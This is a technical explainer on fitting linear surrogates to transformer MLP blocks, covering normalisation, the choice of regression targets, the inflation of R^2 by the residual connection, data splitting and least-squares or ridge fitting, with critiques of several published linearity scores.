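# Linear surrogates for transformer MLP blocks: fitting them, testing them and reading the result

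## What an MLP block computes and what a linear surrogate is

A transformer language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention block moves information between token positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP block (many papers call it the feed-forward network), processes each position separately and has a nonlinear function in the middle. A linear surrogate is one matrix and one bias vector, fitted by regression to approximate the block's output. For some blocks in some models, the approximation is surprisingly close.

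Two single-author preprints measure this directly. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) fits surrogates in six GPT-2 and Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) covers every block of three models with roughly 124 to 160 million parameters, plus two blocks of a 1.1-billion-parameter model as a side check. All of these models are small or old by 2026 standards, so the results are best treated as specific to them.

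### The residual stream and normalisation

At every token position the model keeps a running vector of $d$ numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that first represents the token) and the outputs of all earlier layers. In the smallest GPT-2, $d$ is 768. A block takes a copy of this vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. For the MLP block, with $r$ for the residual stream:

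$$r \leftarrow r + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(r))$$

In GPT-2, the attention block adds its result to $r$ before the MLP block runs. In Pythia, the two blocks run in parallel on the same $r$.

Norm stands for a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a healthy range during training. There are two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

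$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(r) = g \odot \frac{r-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(r) = g \odot \frac{r}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i r_i^2+\epsilon}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the coordinates, $g$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ is coordinate-wise multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed the second version because it takes less computation. Their models ran 7% to 64% faster with it and performed about as well. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen as models that use RMSNorm. The output of either version is the MLP block's normalised input, written $x$ from here on.

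### The standard block and the gated block

The standard MLP block multiplies $x$ by one matrix, applies a fixed function $\phi$ to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$y = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The middle vector is usually four times as long as $x$, so $d = 768$ gives 3,072 hidden units. A simple and common choice for the activation function $\phi$ is ReLU, which is $\max(0, z)$. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, which is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. GELU's graph looks like ReLU's with a rounded corner and a shallow dip just left of zero. The block's write is the vector it adds to the residual stream. This is usually $y$ itself, but some models apply another normalisation to $y$ before adding it.

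Many newer models have a gated MLP instead. It projects $x$ twice, puts the activation on one projection only, and multiplies the two together:

$$y = W_{\text{out}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

If $\phi(z)$ is $z$ times the logistic function of $z$, the block is a SwiGLU, one of several variants that Shazeer compared in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use it. Shazeer also trained a version with no activation function, only the product of two projections. Its log-perplexity on held-out text (the model's prediction loss, where lower is better) was 1.648, compared with 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.677 for the plain ReLU block. These are single training runs, but they suggest that much of a gated block's advantage over a plain one comes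 from the multiplication.

The two matrices of a standard block hold $4d^2$ parameters each and the biases another $5d$, for a total of $8d^2 + 5d$, which Balogh puts at roughly two thirds of a layer's parameters. A surrogate has $d^2 + d$. At $d = 768$, the block has 4,722,432 parameters and the surrogate has 590,592, about an eighth as many. A gated block has three matrices, so Shazeer cut its hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison with the standard block fair, which brings the weight count back to $8d^2$. But llama-160m, the small Llama-style model in Whipp's survey, keeps all 3,072 hidden units, so each block has 7,077,888 parameters, about twelve times as many as its surrogate.

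### The surrogate and the reasons for fitting one

The surrogate is

$$\hat{y} = Wx + b$$

with $W$ a $d \times d$ matrix and $b$ a vector of length $d$. (Strictly the map is affine, because of $b$, but the literature says "linear".) To get $W$ and $b$, a researcher runs the unmodified model over some text, records $x$ and $y$ at each token position, and picks the pair with the smallest average squared error over those records. The pair is then fixed. It is the same for every token of every text, and this is a demanding condition.

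Whipp writes the block as $y = Wx + b + \rho(x)$, where $Wx + b$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\rho(x)$ is the block's output minus that prediction. Any function can be split this way, so only the size of $\rho$ is informative.

People fit linear surrogates mainly to measure how much a trained block uses its nonlinearity. The architecture puts a nonlinearity in every layer, but training may leave some blocks making little use of theirs, and the formula doesn't show which ones. Whipp therefore treats the score of the best linear fit as a measurable property of each trained block, while Balogh looks mainly at how much worse the whole model predicts text once the surrogate is in place.

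A surrogate's matrix can also be multiplied with other matrices or decomposed. Elhage and colleagues traced how attention blocks pass information along by multiplying matrices together, but they had to stop at the MLP block because its GELU is nonlinear. A good surrogate would let such a trace continue approximately. The clearest demonstration of what the fitted matrix might reveal comes from a much smaller network. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, computed the best linear approximation to an MLP with one hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits. They then used singular value decomposition to rank input directions by how strongly the matrix responds to them. When they removed the top four directions from every test image, the accuracy of the original nonlinear network fell below 50%. Removing all ten brought it close to random guessing,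 although a person could still read the digits. This shows that the network depends on the directions found from its linear approximation. However, the digit classifier has only ten classes, while a block in the middle of a language model has hundreds of unlabelled outputs.

The last motive is to reduce computation. Multiplying by a $d \times d$ matrix takes about an eighth of the computation of the standard block. The saving for the whole model is modest unless many blocks are replaced. Balogh estimates that MLP blocks account for about 60% of the computation in a forward pass, so replacing one of the 24 blocks in GPT-2 Medium would save only about 2%.

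### Two other linear maps that are not surrogates

It is tempting to think that the surrogate is what remains of the block when the activation function goes. For the standard block, deleting $\phi$ does leave an affine map. As Balogh notes, the two matrices collapse into one:

$$W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}\,x + W_{\text{out}}b_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{out}}$$

Deleting the activation function gives a map that depends only on the weights, so computing it requires no text. But this assumes that every hidden unit passes its input on unchanged, which trained units do not do. GELU maps strongly negative inputs to nearly zero. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that below about −0.752, a larger input to GELU gives a smaller output, and that units in the trained model it examines are in this range nearly two thirds of the time. In this range GELU returns a value between −0.17 and 0, while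 deletion passes on the raw negative input. In a gated block, deletion leaves the product of the two projections, so the result is quadratic in $x$ rather than linear.

A first-order Taylor expansion is the other candidate for confusion. It starts from one chosen input $x_0$ and extends the block's slope at that point in a straight line:

$$f(x_0) + J(x_0)\,(x - x_0)$$

where $f$ is the block and $J$ is its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives. *Observable Propagation* (2023) linearises MLP blocks and normalisation steps in this way to derive feature vectors, directions in the residual stream that matter for a given output. The expansion is exact at $x_0$ and, in the account of the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), faithful only in a tiny region around it. A surrogate may be exact nowhere. It earns its place by its average error over a large sample of inputs. (Some methods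 compute a new matrix for every input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces the outputs of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 almost exactly in this way, but that is no sign that one matrix would do for all inputs.)

A single ReLU unit with a standard normal input $z$ shows how much these maps can differ.

- Deleting the activation predicts $z$ itself. The prediction is right for positive $z$ and wrong by $|z|$ for negative $z$, and the mean squared error is 0.5.
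- A Taylor expansion around a positive point gives the same line. Around a negative point it gives the constant 0. The error is 0.5 in both cases.
- Least squares gives $0.40 + 0.5z$, with an error of 0.09.

The variance of the unit's output is 0.34. Deletion and expansion therefore do worse than always guessing the average output, while the fitted line accounts for 73% of the variance. Neither can beat the fitted line on the data used for the fit, because both are affine maps and least squares chooses the affine map with the lowest mean squared error.

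### Linear in the normalised input only

Even a perfect surrogate would not make the block a linear function of the residual stream. Under RMSNorm, and ignoring the tiny $\epsilon$, the surrogate as a function of $r$ is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{W(g \odot r)}{\mathrm{RMS}(r)} + b$$

Doubling $r$ also doubles its root mean square. Zhang and Sennrich use this property to show that rescaling does not change the normalised vector. So $\hat{y}$ stays the same, whereas the output of a map linear in $r$ would double.

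The division is the only step in LayerNorm that isn't affine. Elhage and colleagues show that the other steps (subtracting the mean, multiplying by $g$ and adding $\beta$) can be folded into the neighbouring matrix. At each position, the surrogate therefore multiplies $r$ by a fixed matrix and by a number that varies with position, then adds a constant. This form is still useful because the residual stream is a sum of earlier writes. At a given position, every write is multiplied by the same matrix and scale factor, so an analyst can calculate how much each one contributes to $\hat{y}$.

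### Squared error, loss and perplexity

Researchers score a surrogate in two places: at the block's output, and at the far end of the model, where it predicts text.

At the block's output the basic quantity is the mean squared error, the average over $N$ token positions of the squared length of the unexplained part:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i \rVert^2$$

Its size depends on how large the block's outputs happen to be, so the usual score divides it by their variance:

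$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

with $\bar{y}$ the average output. This is the share of variance explained. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are possible. If the tokens in the sum played no part in the fit, the score is a held-out $R^2$. Belrose and Rigg report the complement, $1 - R^2$, as the fraction of variance unexplained.

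The basic measure at the model's output is the cross-entropy loss. The model assigns a probability $p_i$ to each token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of $-\ln p_i$, measured in nats. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 64 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 64. A surrogate's effect on the model is the rise in loss or perplexity when it replaces the block and nothing else changes.

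Whipp reports swap costs in points of perplexity, and these need converting before one can compare them. On his WikiText-2 test text (Wikipedia articles) GPT-2 has a perplexity of 64.25. With a surrogate in place of the second MLP block it is 0.77 points higher, at 65.02. In nats:

$$\ln\frac{65.02}{64.25} \approx 0.012$$

The same 0.77-point rise in perplexity would add about 0.019 nats to the loss of llama-160m, because that model starts from a perplexity of 41.17. Balogh reports percentage changes, which can be converted to nats without the starting perplexity. A rise of $p$ per cent is $\ln(1 + p/100)$ nats, so 2% is close to 0.02 nats. Comparisons in nats still need some caution when two models split text into tokens differently, because the loss is an average per token.

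A fit can answer the following questions about a given block:

- How much of the variance of its output, on a given kind of text, does the best single affine map explain?
- How much prediction loss does the model suffer when that map replaces the block?
- Does the map do better than a table that stores one average output per token and ignores the context?
- How much more of the output can a small nonlinear replacement recover?

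## Choosing the input, the output and the text to sample

A researcher can record the vectors for a fit at several points in a layer. The choice of points determines what the fit measures, and a poor choice can raise the score from 0 to 0.99 with no change in the model. The choice of text also affects the fit, because least squares minimizes error only on the sampled inputs.

### What the MLP block receives

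GPT-2 runs its attention and MLP blocks in sequence. With $r$ for the stream entering the layer:

$$r' = r + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}_1(r)), \qquad r'' = r' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}_2(r'))$$

Pythia takes its parallel layout from an earlier model, GPT-NeoX:

$$r'' = r + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}_1(r)) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}_2(r))$$

*GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) gives efficiency as the main reason for the parallel layout, which needs fewer exchanges between chips when a model is split across several of them. Its developers meant to use one normalisation for both the attention and MLP blocks, but gave each block its own by mistake. Google's PaLM does use one for both, according to *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022).

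GPT-2's MLP input therefore includes what the same layer's attention block gathered from other positions, while Pythia's includes only what earlier layers gathered. In Pythia's first layer, no attention block has run yet, so the input depends only on the current token. Balogh suspects that replacing Pythia's MLP blocks degrades the model more because they must do more nonlinear computation without the same layer's attention output. But the two families also differ in position encoding and training data, so comparing them can't establish whether this is the reason.

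The simplest way to get the right input is to attach a hook, a function that the software calls with the MLP module's input and output every time the module runs. Whipp does this, and it works for both layouts. The "hidden states" that software libraries return are easier to misuse because they are usually the streams between layers. In Pythia that is the right stream, but before normalisation. In GPT-2 it lacks the current layer's attention output. Fitting a surrogate from that GPT-2 stream shows how much of the MLP's write can be predicted before attention has run, and any error caused by the missing information will be wrongly attributed to the MLP block.

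### Raw output and write

The raw output and the write differ only in models that normalise the output before adding it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) lists Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 among them. If $u$ is the raw output, the write in these models is

$$w = \gamma \odot \frac{u}{\mathrm{RMS}(u)}$$

with $\gamma$ a learned vector. (People call this arrangement "post-norm", a name that also belongs to the original transformer's layout. There, as *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) describes it, the normalisation comes after the addition and acts on the whole stream.)

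A surrogate for the raw output $u$ and a surrogate for the write $w$ can get quite different scores. If a surrogate predicts $u$ with the right direction but half the right length, its error on $u is large, but the normalisation restores the length and the write is correct. A fit to $u$ also gives most weight to positions where $u$ is long, whereas after normalisation the writes have similar lengths at all positions. The raw output is the better target for studying the MLP's own function, and the write is better for studying what the rest of the model receives. In a swap test, a surrogate for $u$ goes before the output normalisation and a surrogate for $w$ goes after it.

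Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of the MLP block. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 normalise only the output, so their MLP blocks take the residual stream directly as input. For OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, a surrogate of the raw output would be linear in the residual stream, which is impossible in GPT-2.

The usual combinations of input and target answer these questions:

| Input | Target | Question |
|---|---|---|
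| Normalised input | Raw output | How close is the MLP's own function to one affine map? |
| Normalised input | Write | How well can one affine map supply what the MLP block adds to the stream? |
| Stream before the MLP's normalisation | Write | How close to affine are the normalisation and the MLP together? |
| Stream entering the layer | Everything the layer adds | How much of attention and MLP together can a map reproduce from one position? |
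| Stream entering the layer | Stream leaving the layer | How much of the new stream is predictable, including the part that the layer left alone? |

### The inflation caused by the residual connection

The last row of the table is where scores become misleading. Take a stream with variance 100 and a write with variance 1, uncorrelated with the stream. A surrogate that predicts no write at all, only its average, has $R^2 = 0$ on the write. Now use the updated stream as the target. The same surrogate copies the old stream forward and misses only the write, so its error is 1 out of a total variance of 101:

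$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{101} \approx 0.99$$

This holds for any linear fit from the stream. With $w$ for whatever was added to the stream, the error in predicting the updated stream with a matrix $A$ and bias $b$ is

$$(r + w) - (Ar + b) = w - \big((A - I)\,r + b\big)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The right-hand side is the error in predicting $w$ with the matrix $A - I$. The two fits are therefore the same fit, with the same unexplained part, and only the variance in the denominator differs:

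$$R^2_{\text{stream}} = 1 - (1 - R^2_{\text{write}})\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\mathrm{Var}(r+w)}$$

In the example, write scores of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 become stream scores of 0.990, 0.995 and 0.999. Every surrogate from useless to perfect therefore gets a stream score between 0.99 and 1. Readers need the ratio of the two variances to recover the write score from the stream score.

The ratio also changes with depth. *GeoNorm* (2026) notes that the stream's norm typically grows from layer to layer as writes accumulate in models that normalise a block's input. Unless the writes grow at the same rate, later layers get higher stream scores without being any more linear.

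Balogh also points out that a layer can be approximately linear even if its MLP is highly nonlinear, provided the MLP's output is small compared with the residual stream. His surrogates predict only the MLP's output, so the residual stream doesn't inflate their fit scores. But when that output is small, errors in predicting it also do little harm to the model's performance. This is one reason why a small drop in performance after replacing a block with its surrogate is weak evidence that the block is linear.

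Maps from stream to stream are useful for tracing features (meaningful directions in the stream). In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) fit linear maps from the stream at one layer to the stream several layers later, to find out whether a given feature was carried along or newly computed. The target should include the old stream for that question, but not for a question about what a block computes, so *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) regresses the block's write on the stream.

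### *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*

The best-known claim about linearity in transformers rests on a stream-to-stream score. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, collected the stream vectors of $n$ tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix $X$ and those at the next layer as the rows of $Y$. They subtracted the mean from each, divided each by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to get $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, and defined

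$$\text{linearity score} = 1 - \min_{A \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times d}} \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y \rVert^2$$

They describe this as a generalisation of Procrustes similarity, which measures how well one cloud of points can be matched to another using only rotations and reflections. Their version allows any matrix. The score is the ordinary $R^2$ of an affine fit, computed over all coordinates together, because $A$ can undo any scaling of $X$, and dividing $Y$ by its norm is the same as dividing the squared error by the total variance. It is measured on the tokens used for the fit, and the paper mentions no held-out tokens.

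The scores were close to 1 in every decoder tested, including models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, and the abstract gives 0.99. When the researchers subtracted the stream entering each layer and scored only what the layer added, linearity fell significantly. They show the drop in a graph but give no numbers in the text. They also found that each layer adds very little compared with the stream, which they say partly explains the high scores. This is the inflation derived above, and it is the main objection to the claim in the paper's title.

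Even without the old stream, the score covers everything the layer adds, including the attention output as well as the MLP's. The attention output depends on other positions, which a map applied to one position at a time has no access to. A low score could therefore come from the MLP's nonlinearity or from information that arrived through attention.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, fits this kind of map, from the stream entering a layer to what the layer adds. In Mistral 7B the score is 0.17 at layer 0, 0.45 at layer 5, 0.58 at layer 15, 0.64 at layer 25 and 0.93 at the last layer. These scores are hard to reconcile with a nearly linear transformer. They are also probably too high, because Salfati computes them on the same 8,192 tokens he used for the fit, only two per input dimension, and his formula does not subtract the average update from the target. For GPT-2 he reports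 about 0.95 at every depth, while Whipp's held-out scores for the MLP blocks of the same model range from 0.22 to 0.996.

#### Changes over training

Razzhigaev and colleagues also scored saved checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. The average score fell gradually in every model. Fine-tuning, tested with seven models and four tasks, always raised it, by amounts ranging from 0.004 for GPT-2 on one small dataset to 0.382 for OPT-1.3B on yes-or-no questions.

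The pretraining result uses the score that includes the old stream, while the fine-tuning table uses the one that leaves it out, so together they don't show that pretraining makes a model less linear and fine-tuning reverses this. By the formula above, the score that includes the stream also falls if layers add more relative to the stream, even if the additions stay equally linear. The fall over pretraining could come from a change in the size of the additions, in their linearity, or both.

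The same distinction helps explain a result that the researchers call contradictory. They trained small models with an extra penalty that pushed the streams of successive layers to point in similar directions, and the layers became less linear. (Average scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, rose from 43.3 to 46.1 in the 650-million-parameter model and from 41.1 to 42.8 in the smaller one.) The penalty mainly limits how far a layer turns the stream, and the smaller change need not be linear.

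#### Later uses of the score

*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) measures the linear fit's error for each token as the distance between the mapped vector and the actual vector at the next layer. In 13 models, tokens whose vectors retained more of the preceding text tended to have smaller errors. The correlation ranged from 0.05 in Llama 3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma 2 9B. However, the error is not divided by the size of the token's update, so a token can look linear because the layer hardly changed it.

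Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026), in *MLLM-Microscope*, applied the score to LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, two models built on Mistral 7B that take images as well as text. They reported almost perfectly linear behaviour for both text and image tokens. The data came from 16 questions in a school science dataset, with 1,563 text tokens and 21,964 image tokens, each represented by a vector of 4,096 numbers.

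The text result provides no evidence, because a matrix with 4,096 rows can map 1,563 linearly independent vectors to any targets. The best fit therefore has zero error and scores 1 even if the next layer consists of random numbers. There are enough image tokens to avoid this guaranteed perfect fit, but without held-out data they would still score about 0.19 on pure noise (4,096 divided by 21,964).

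The paper also reports a "centered" score, meant to exclude the old stream. As printed, it minimises

$$\lVert \tilde T_i A - (\tilde T_{i+1} - \tilde T_i) \rVert^2 = \lVert \tilde T_i (A + I) - \tilde T_{i+1} \rVert^2$$

where $\tilde T_i$ holds the normalised text vectors at layer $i$. Since $A$ can be any matrix, so can $A + I$, and the minimum is the same as for the ordinary score. To exclude the old stream, the formula would have to divide by the size of the difference. If the software follows the printed formula, the finding that both versions are highly linear is a consequence of the algebra.

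### Sampling the text

The next choice is what text to run through the model. Whipp uses WikiText-2 in sequences of 128 tokens and keeps between 15,000 and 30,000 tokens per block. Balogh fits on 10,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles.

Sequence length affects which inputs occur. GPT-2 accepts 1,024 tokens, but in a sequence of 128 tokens no position has more than 127 tokens before it. Short sequences also contain a larger share of first positions, one in 128 instead of one in 1,024, and activations at the first position can be extreme outliers.

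The number of tokens overstates how much independent data there is. 15,000 tokens make up about 117 passages of 128 tokens, and neighbouring tokens share a topic and most of their context. This matters most when splitting the data between fitting and testing. If a researcher shuffles all the tokens and holds out a fifth at random, about 96% of the test tokens will have at least one immediate neighbour in the fitting set. The test then partly measures how well the map does on passages it was fitted on. Assigning each document entirely to fitting or testing prevents this.

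Both preprints keep the text in order, though neither splits it by document. Whipp holds out the last 20% of the tokens. Balogh fits on the first 10,000 tokens and evaluates on tokens 30,000 to 80,000, and the gap makes it unlikely that one article appears in both sets. Each cut divides at most one article, so leakage between the fitting and evaluation sets should be small.

Whipp also cut the text into five contiguous pieces and tested on each in turn. Across all 36 blocks, the standard deviation between pieces averaged 0.024 and never exceeded 0.062, which suggests fairly stable scores. But GPT-2's block 10 (the eleventh, since he counts from 0) scores 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 in a run with about twice as many tokens, and 0.43 ± 0.06 in the five-piece test. Whipp attributes the difference between 0.67 and 0.74 to sampling but does not discuss the 0.43. If the survey's held-out fifth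 were one of the five pieces, the standard deviation would have to be at least 0.118 rather than the reported 0.06, so the two tests must differ in either the tokens or the way they are scored. For blocks in the middle of the range, a single $R^2$ may be off by much more than the quoted spread.

The token, its position in the sequence and the document it came from are worth saving with each pair of vectors. Saving them adds almost no overhead to the run, and they are needed later to separate out the first positions, build a token table or redo the split by document.

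### Whipp's test on three corpora

A score from Wikipedia might reflect Wikipedia more than the model. To check, Whipp repeated the survey on *Moby-Dick* and on Henry Dudeney's puzzle book *Amusements in Mathematics*, with 15,000 tokens from each. He then compared the profile of each model, meaning its twelve block scores in order, with the profile from WikiText-2:

| | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
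|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, *Moby-Dick* | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Correlation, maths puzzles | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The average shift in $R^2$ was between 0.03 and 0.07, and the largest for a single block was about 0.20. Blocks that are nearly linear on Wikipedia are also nearly linear on the other two texts, and the contrast between GPT-2 and Pythia remains. This is good evidence that the profile depends mostly on the model rather than the text. Whipp acknowledges that the evidence covers only English prose and names source code as one of the obvious next tests.

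Whipp fitted a new map for each corpus, so the test shows only that if an affine map approximates a block well on Wikipedia, some affine map, possibly a different one, also approximates it well on *Moby-Dick*. Anyone who wants to interpret the fitted matrix, or leave it in the model permanently, needs to know whether the Wikipedia map still works on the novel. Testing that requires fitting on one corpus and scoring on another.

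Balogh's results suggest that finer details may not carry over to other text. In GPT-2 Medium, he listed 221 tokens for which replacing the MLP block at layer 12 raised the loss by more than 0.05 nats on average, then measured the same tokens on other text. The old and new averages had a correlation of 0.04 on different Wikipedia articles and −0.06 on fiction. Noise probably explains part of this mismatch, since a token needed only ten occurrences to be listed and a few large values dominate the averages. The averages also measure the effect on loss, not the fit itself, so it remains unclear how well a fitted matrix would transfer.

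## Fitting the map by least squares

After recording $x$ and $y$ at every token position, a researcher can fit the surrogate with a single linear solve and no training loop. Training the map by gradient descent instead and stopping too early, or fitting it on too few tokens, makes a block look less linear than it is.

### The closed-form solution

The task is to minimise the average of $\lVert y - Wx - b \rVert^2$ over the recorded tokens. For any choice of $W$, the best bias is the one that brings the average error to zero:

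$$b = \bar y - W\bar x$$

With this $b$, the error at each token is $(y - \bar y) - W(x - \bar x)$. Setting the derivative of its average squared length with respect to $W$ to zero gives

$$W\,\mathrm{Cov}(x) = \mathrm{Cov}(y,x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W = \mathrm{Cov}(y,x)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}(x)$ is the $d \times d$ covariance matrix of the input, and $\mathrm{Cov}(y,x)$ contains the covariance of each output coordinate with each input coordinate. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) gives the full derivation and uses the result to compress models, mostly by replacing attention blocks.

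The single ReLU unit with a standard normal input $z$ provides a quick check of the formulas. The covariance of its output with $z$ is 0.5, the variance of $z$ is 1 and the average output is 0.40, so the fitted line is $0.40 + 0.5z$.

At the solution, the unexplained part is uncorrelated with every input coordinate over the fitting tokens, so no further linear correction can reduce the error on those tokens. The fit consists of $d$ separate regressions, one for each output coordinate and its row of $W$. They share the same $\mathrm{Cov}(x)$, but an output coordinate with very large variance can't distort the rows for the others. Whipp finds one such coordinate in GPT-2, with about 100 times the median variance, which dominates the overall $R^2$.

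### The procedure

A researcher first divides the documents into three sets: one for fitting, one for choosing a penalty and one for the final score. They then run the following code.

```
n, sx, sy, Sxx, Syx = zeros, in double precision
for doc in fitting_docs:
    X, Y = record(model, block, doc)      # one row per token
    n   += number of rows in X
    sx  += column sums of X;   sy  += column sums of Y
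    Sxx += X.T @ X;            Syx += Y.T @ X

mx, my = sx / n, sy / n
Cxx = Sxx / n - outer(mx, mx)
Cyx = Syx / n - outer(my, mx)

for lam in [1e-8, 1e-6, 1e-4, 1e-3, 1e-2, 1e-1, 1]:
    alpha = lam * trace(Cxx) / d
    W = Cyx @ inverse(Cxx + alpha * I)    # use a linear solver
    b = my - W @ mx
    score W, b on validation_docs

keep the best W, b and report R2 on test_docs
```

Storing running sums instead of the activations saves space when the sample is large. For a model with $d = 2{,}560$, the inputs and outputs of one block over a million tokens take up about 20 gigabytes in single precision, while the two matrices of sums take up about 0.1 gigabytes in double precision. The sums also speed up the penalty search, because each new penalty value needs another solve but no new run of the model.

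Double precision matters because the code subtracts large numbers from each other. Suppose an input coordinate has a mean of 100 and a variance of 0.01. Its average square is 10,000.01, and the code must subtract 10,000 to get the variance. Single-precision numbers of that size are about 0.001 apart, so at best one digit of the variance is accurate. *RidgeFill* (Johnston and Smith, 2026) computes the individual products in single precision and adds them up in double, one document at a time. This is a sensible compromise on graphics cards, which are much slower in double precision.

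Erdogan and colleagues give the total work as order $d^3 + nd^2$ for $n$ tokens. For a million tokens of Pythia-2.8B, the two matrix sums take roughly $1.3 \times 10^{13}$ multiplications per block, compared with about $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ to run the model on the same text. Collecting the sums for all 32 blocks in one pass adds only about 15% to the arithmetic.

### The ridge penalty and Balogh's recipe

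The penalty in the code turns least squares into ridge regression, which adds $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared entries of $W$ to the average error. The solution becomes

$$W = \mathrm{Cov}(y,x)\,\big(\mathrm{Cov}(x) + \alpha I\big)^{-1}$$

The penalty multiplies the least-squares weights along each principal direction of the inputs by $v/(v+\alpha)$, where $v$ is the input variance in that direction. It hardly changes the weights where $v$ is much larger than $\alpha$ and nearly removes them where $v$ is much smaller. A small sample gives the least reliable weights in low-variance directions, so some shrinkage usually helps on new text. Too much shrinkage removes weights that the block uses, so choosing $\alpha$ requires validation data.

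Johnston and Smith use ridge regression for a different target, the input of a late layer, which they predict from the stream at a middle layer. Their penalty is $\lambda$ times the average variance of the input coordinates, as in the code above. For most of their models, they searched for $\lambda$ between $10^{-4}$ and 1 on held-out documents, and nearly every search ended at 0.01 or 0.03. On the three smaller models, the next-best value scored almost the same.

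Using their value for an MLP block would still be risky, because a few extreme coordinates can dominate the average variance. Suppose there are 768 uncorrelated inputs, one with variance 10,000 and the rest with variance 1. The average variance is 14, so $\lambda = 0.03$ gives $\alpha = 0.42$, which shrinks the weights on every variance-1 coordinate by 30%.

Balogh reaches the ridge solution by another route. He records 10,000 tokens, subtracts the means, and stacks the inputs and outputs as the rows of two matrices $X_c$ and $Y_c$. A singular value decomposition splits the inputs into $X_c = USV^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are directions in input space and each singular value $s_j$ measures how much the inputs vary along one of them. The map is then

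$$W^\top = V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{s_j}{s_j^2 + 0.01}\right) U^\top Y_c$$

with the same formula for $b$ as before. This route avoids forming $\mathrm{Cov}(x)$, which squares the singular values and so makes rounding errors worse. The price is that all the recorded vectors must be in memory at once.

Balogh's penalty of 0.01 is very weak. With 10,000 tokens, it corresponds to $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ in the covariance formula, because $s_j^2$ is $n$ times the variance along direction $j$. Even a direction with a variance of 0.01 keeps 99.99% of its weight. The penalty stops the code from dividing by numbers close to zero, but it gives almost no protection against overfitting. If the inputs have an average variance of 1, Johnston and Smith's 0.03 is 30,000 times as strong.

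(Numerical stability is often the only purpose. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026), which fits linear maps between the attention caches of different models, gives this reason for its own penalty of 0.01. It fits on about 128,000 tokens.)

### Why the inputs are ill-conditioned

The condition number of $\mathrm{Cov}(x)$ is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. These eigenvalues are the largest and smallest variances of $x$ along any direction. When the condition number is large, small rounding errors can produce large errors in $W$. Balogh gives $10^7$ to $10^8$ as typical for transformer activations, and Whipp reports about $3 \times 10^7$ for the input covariance in GPT-2.

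One cause is LayerNorm. Before it applies the learned scale $g$ and shift $\beta$, it makes the coordinates sum to zero. If no entry of $g$ is zero, every output of LayerNorm therefore satisfies

$$\sum_i \frac{x_i - \beta_i}{g_i} = 0$$

The inputs never vary in the direction $v = (1/g_1, \dots, 1/g_d)$, so $\mathrm{Cov}(x)$ has an eigenvalue of exactly zero and no inverse. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, analyses the general case, where the inputs lie in a hyperplane and the data can't determine the component of the weights perpendicular to it.

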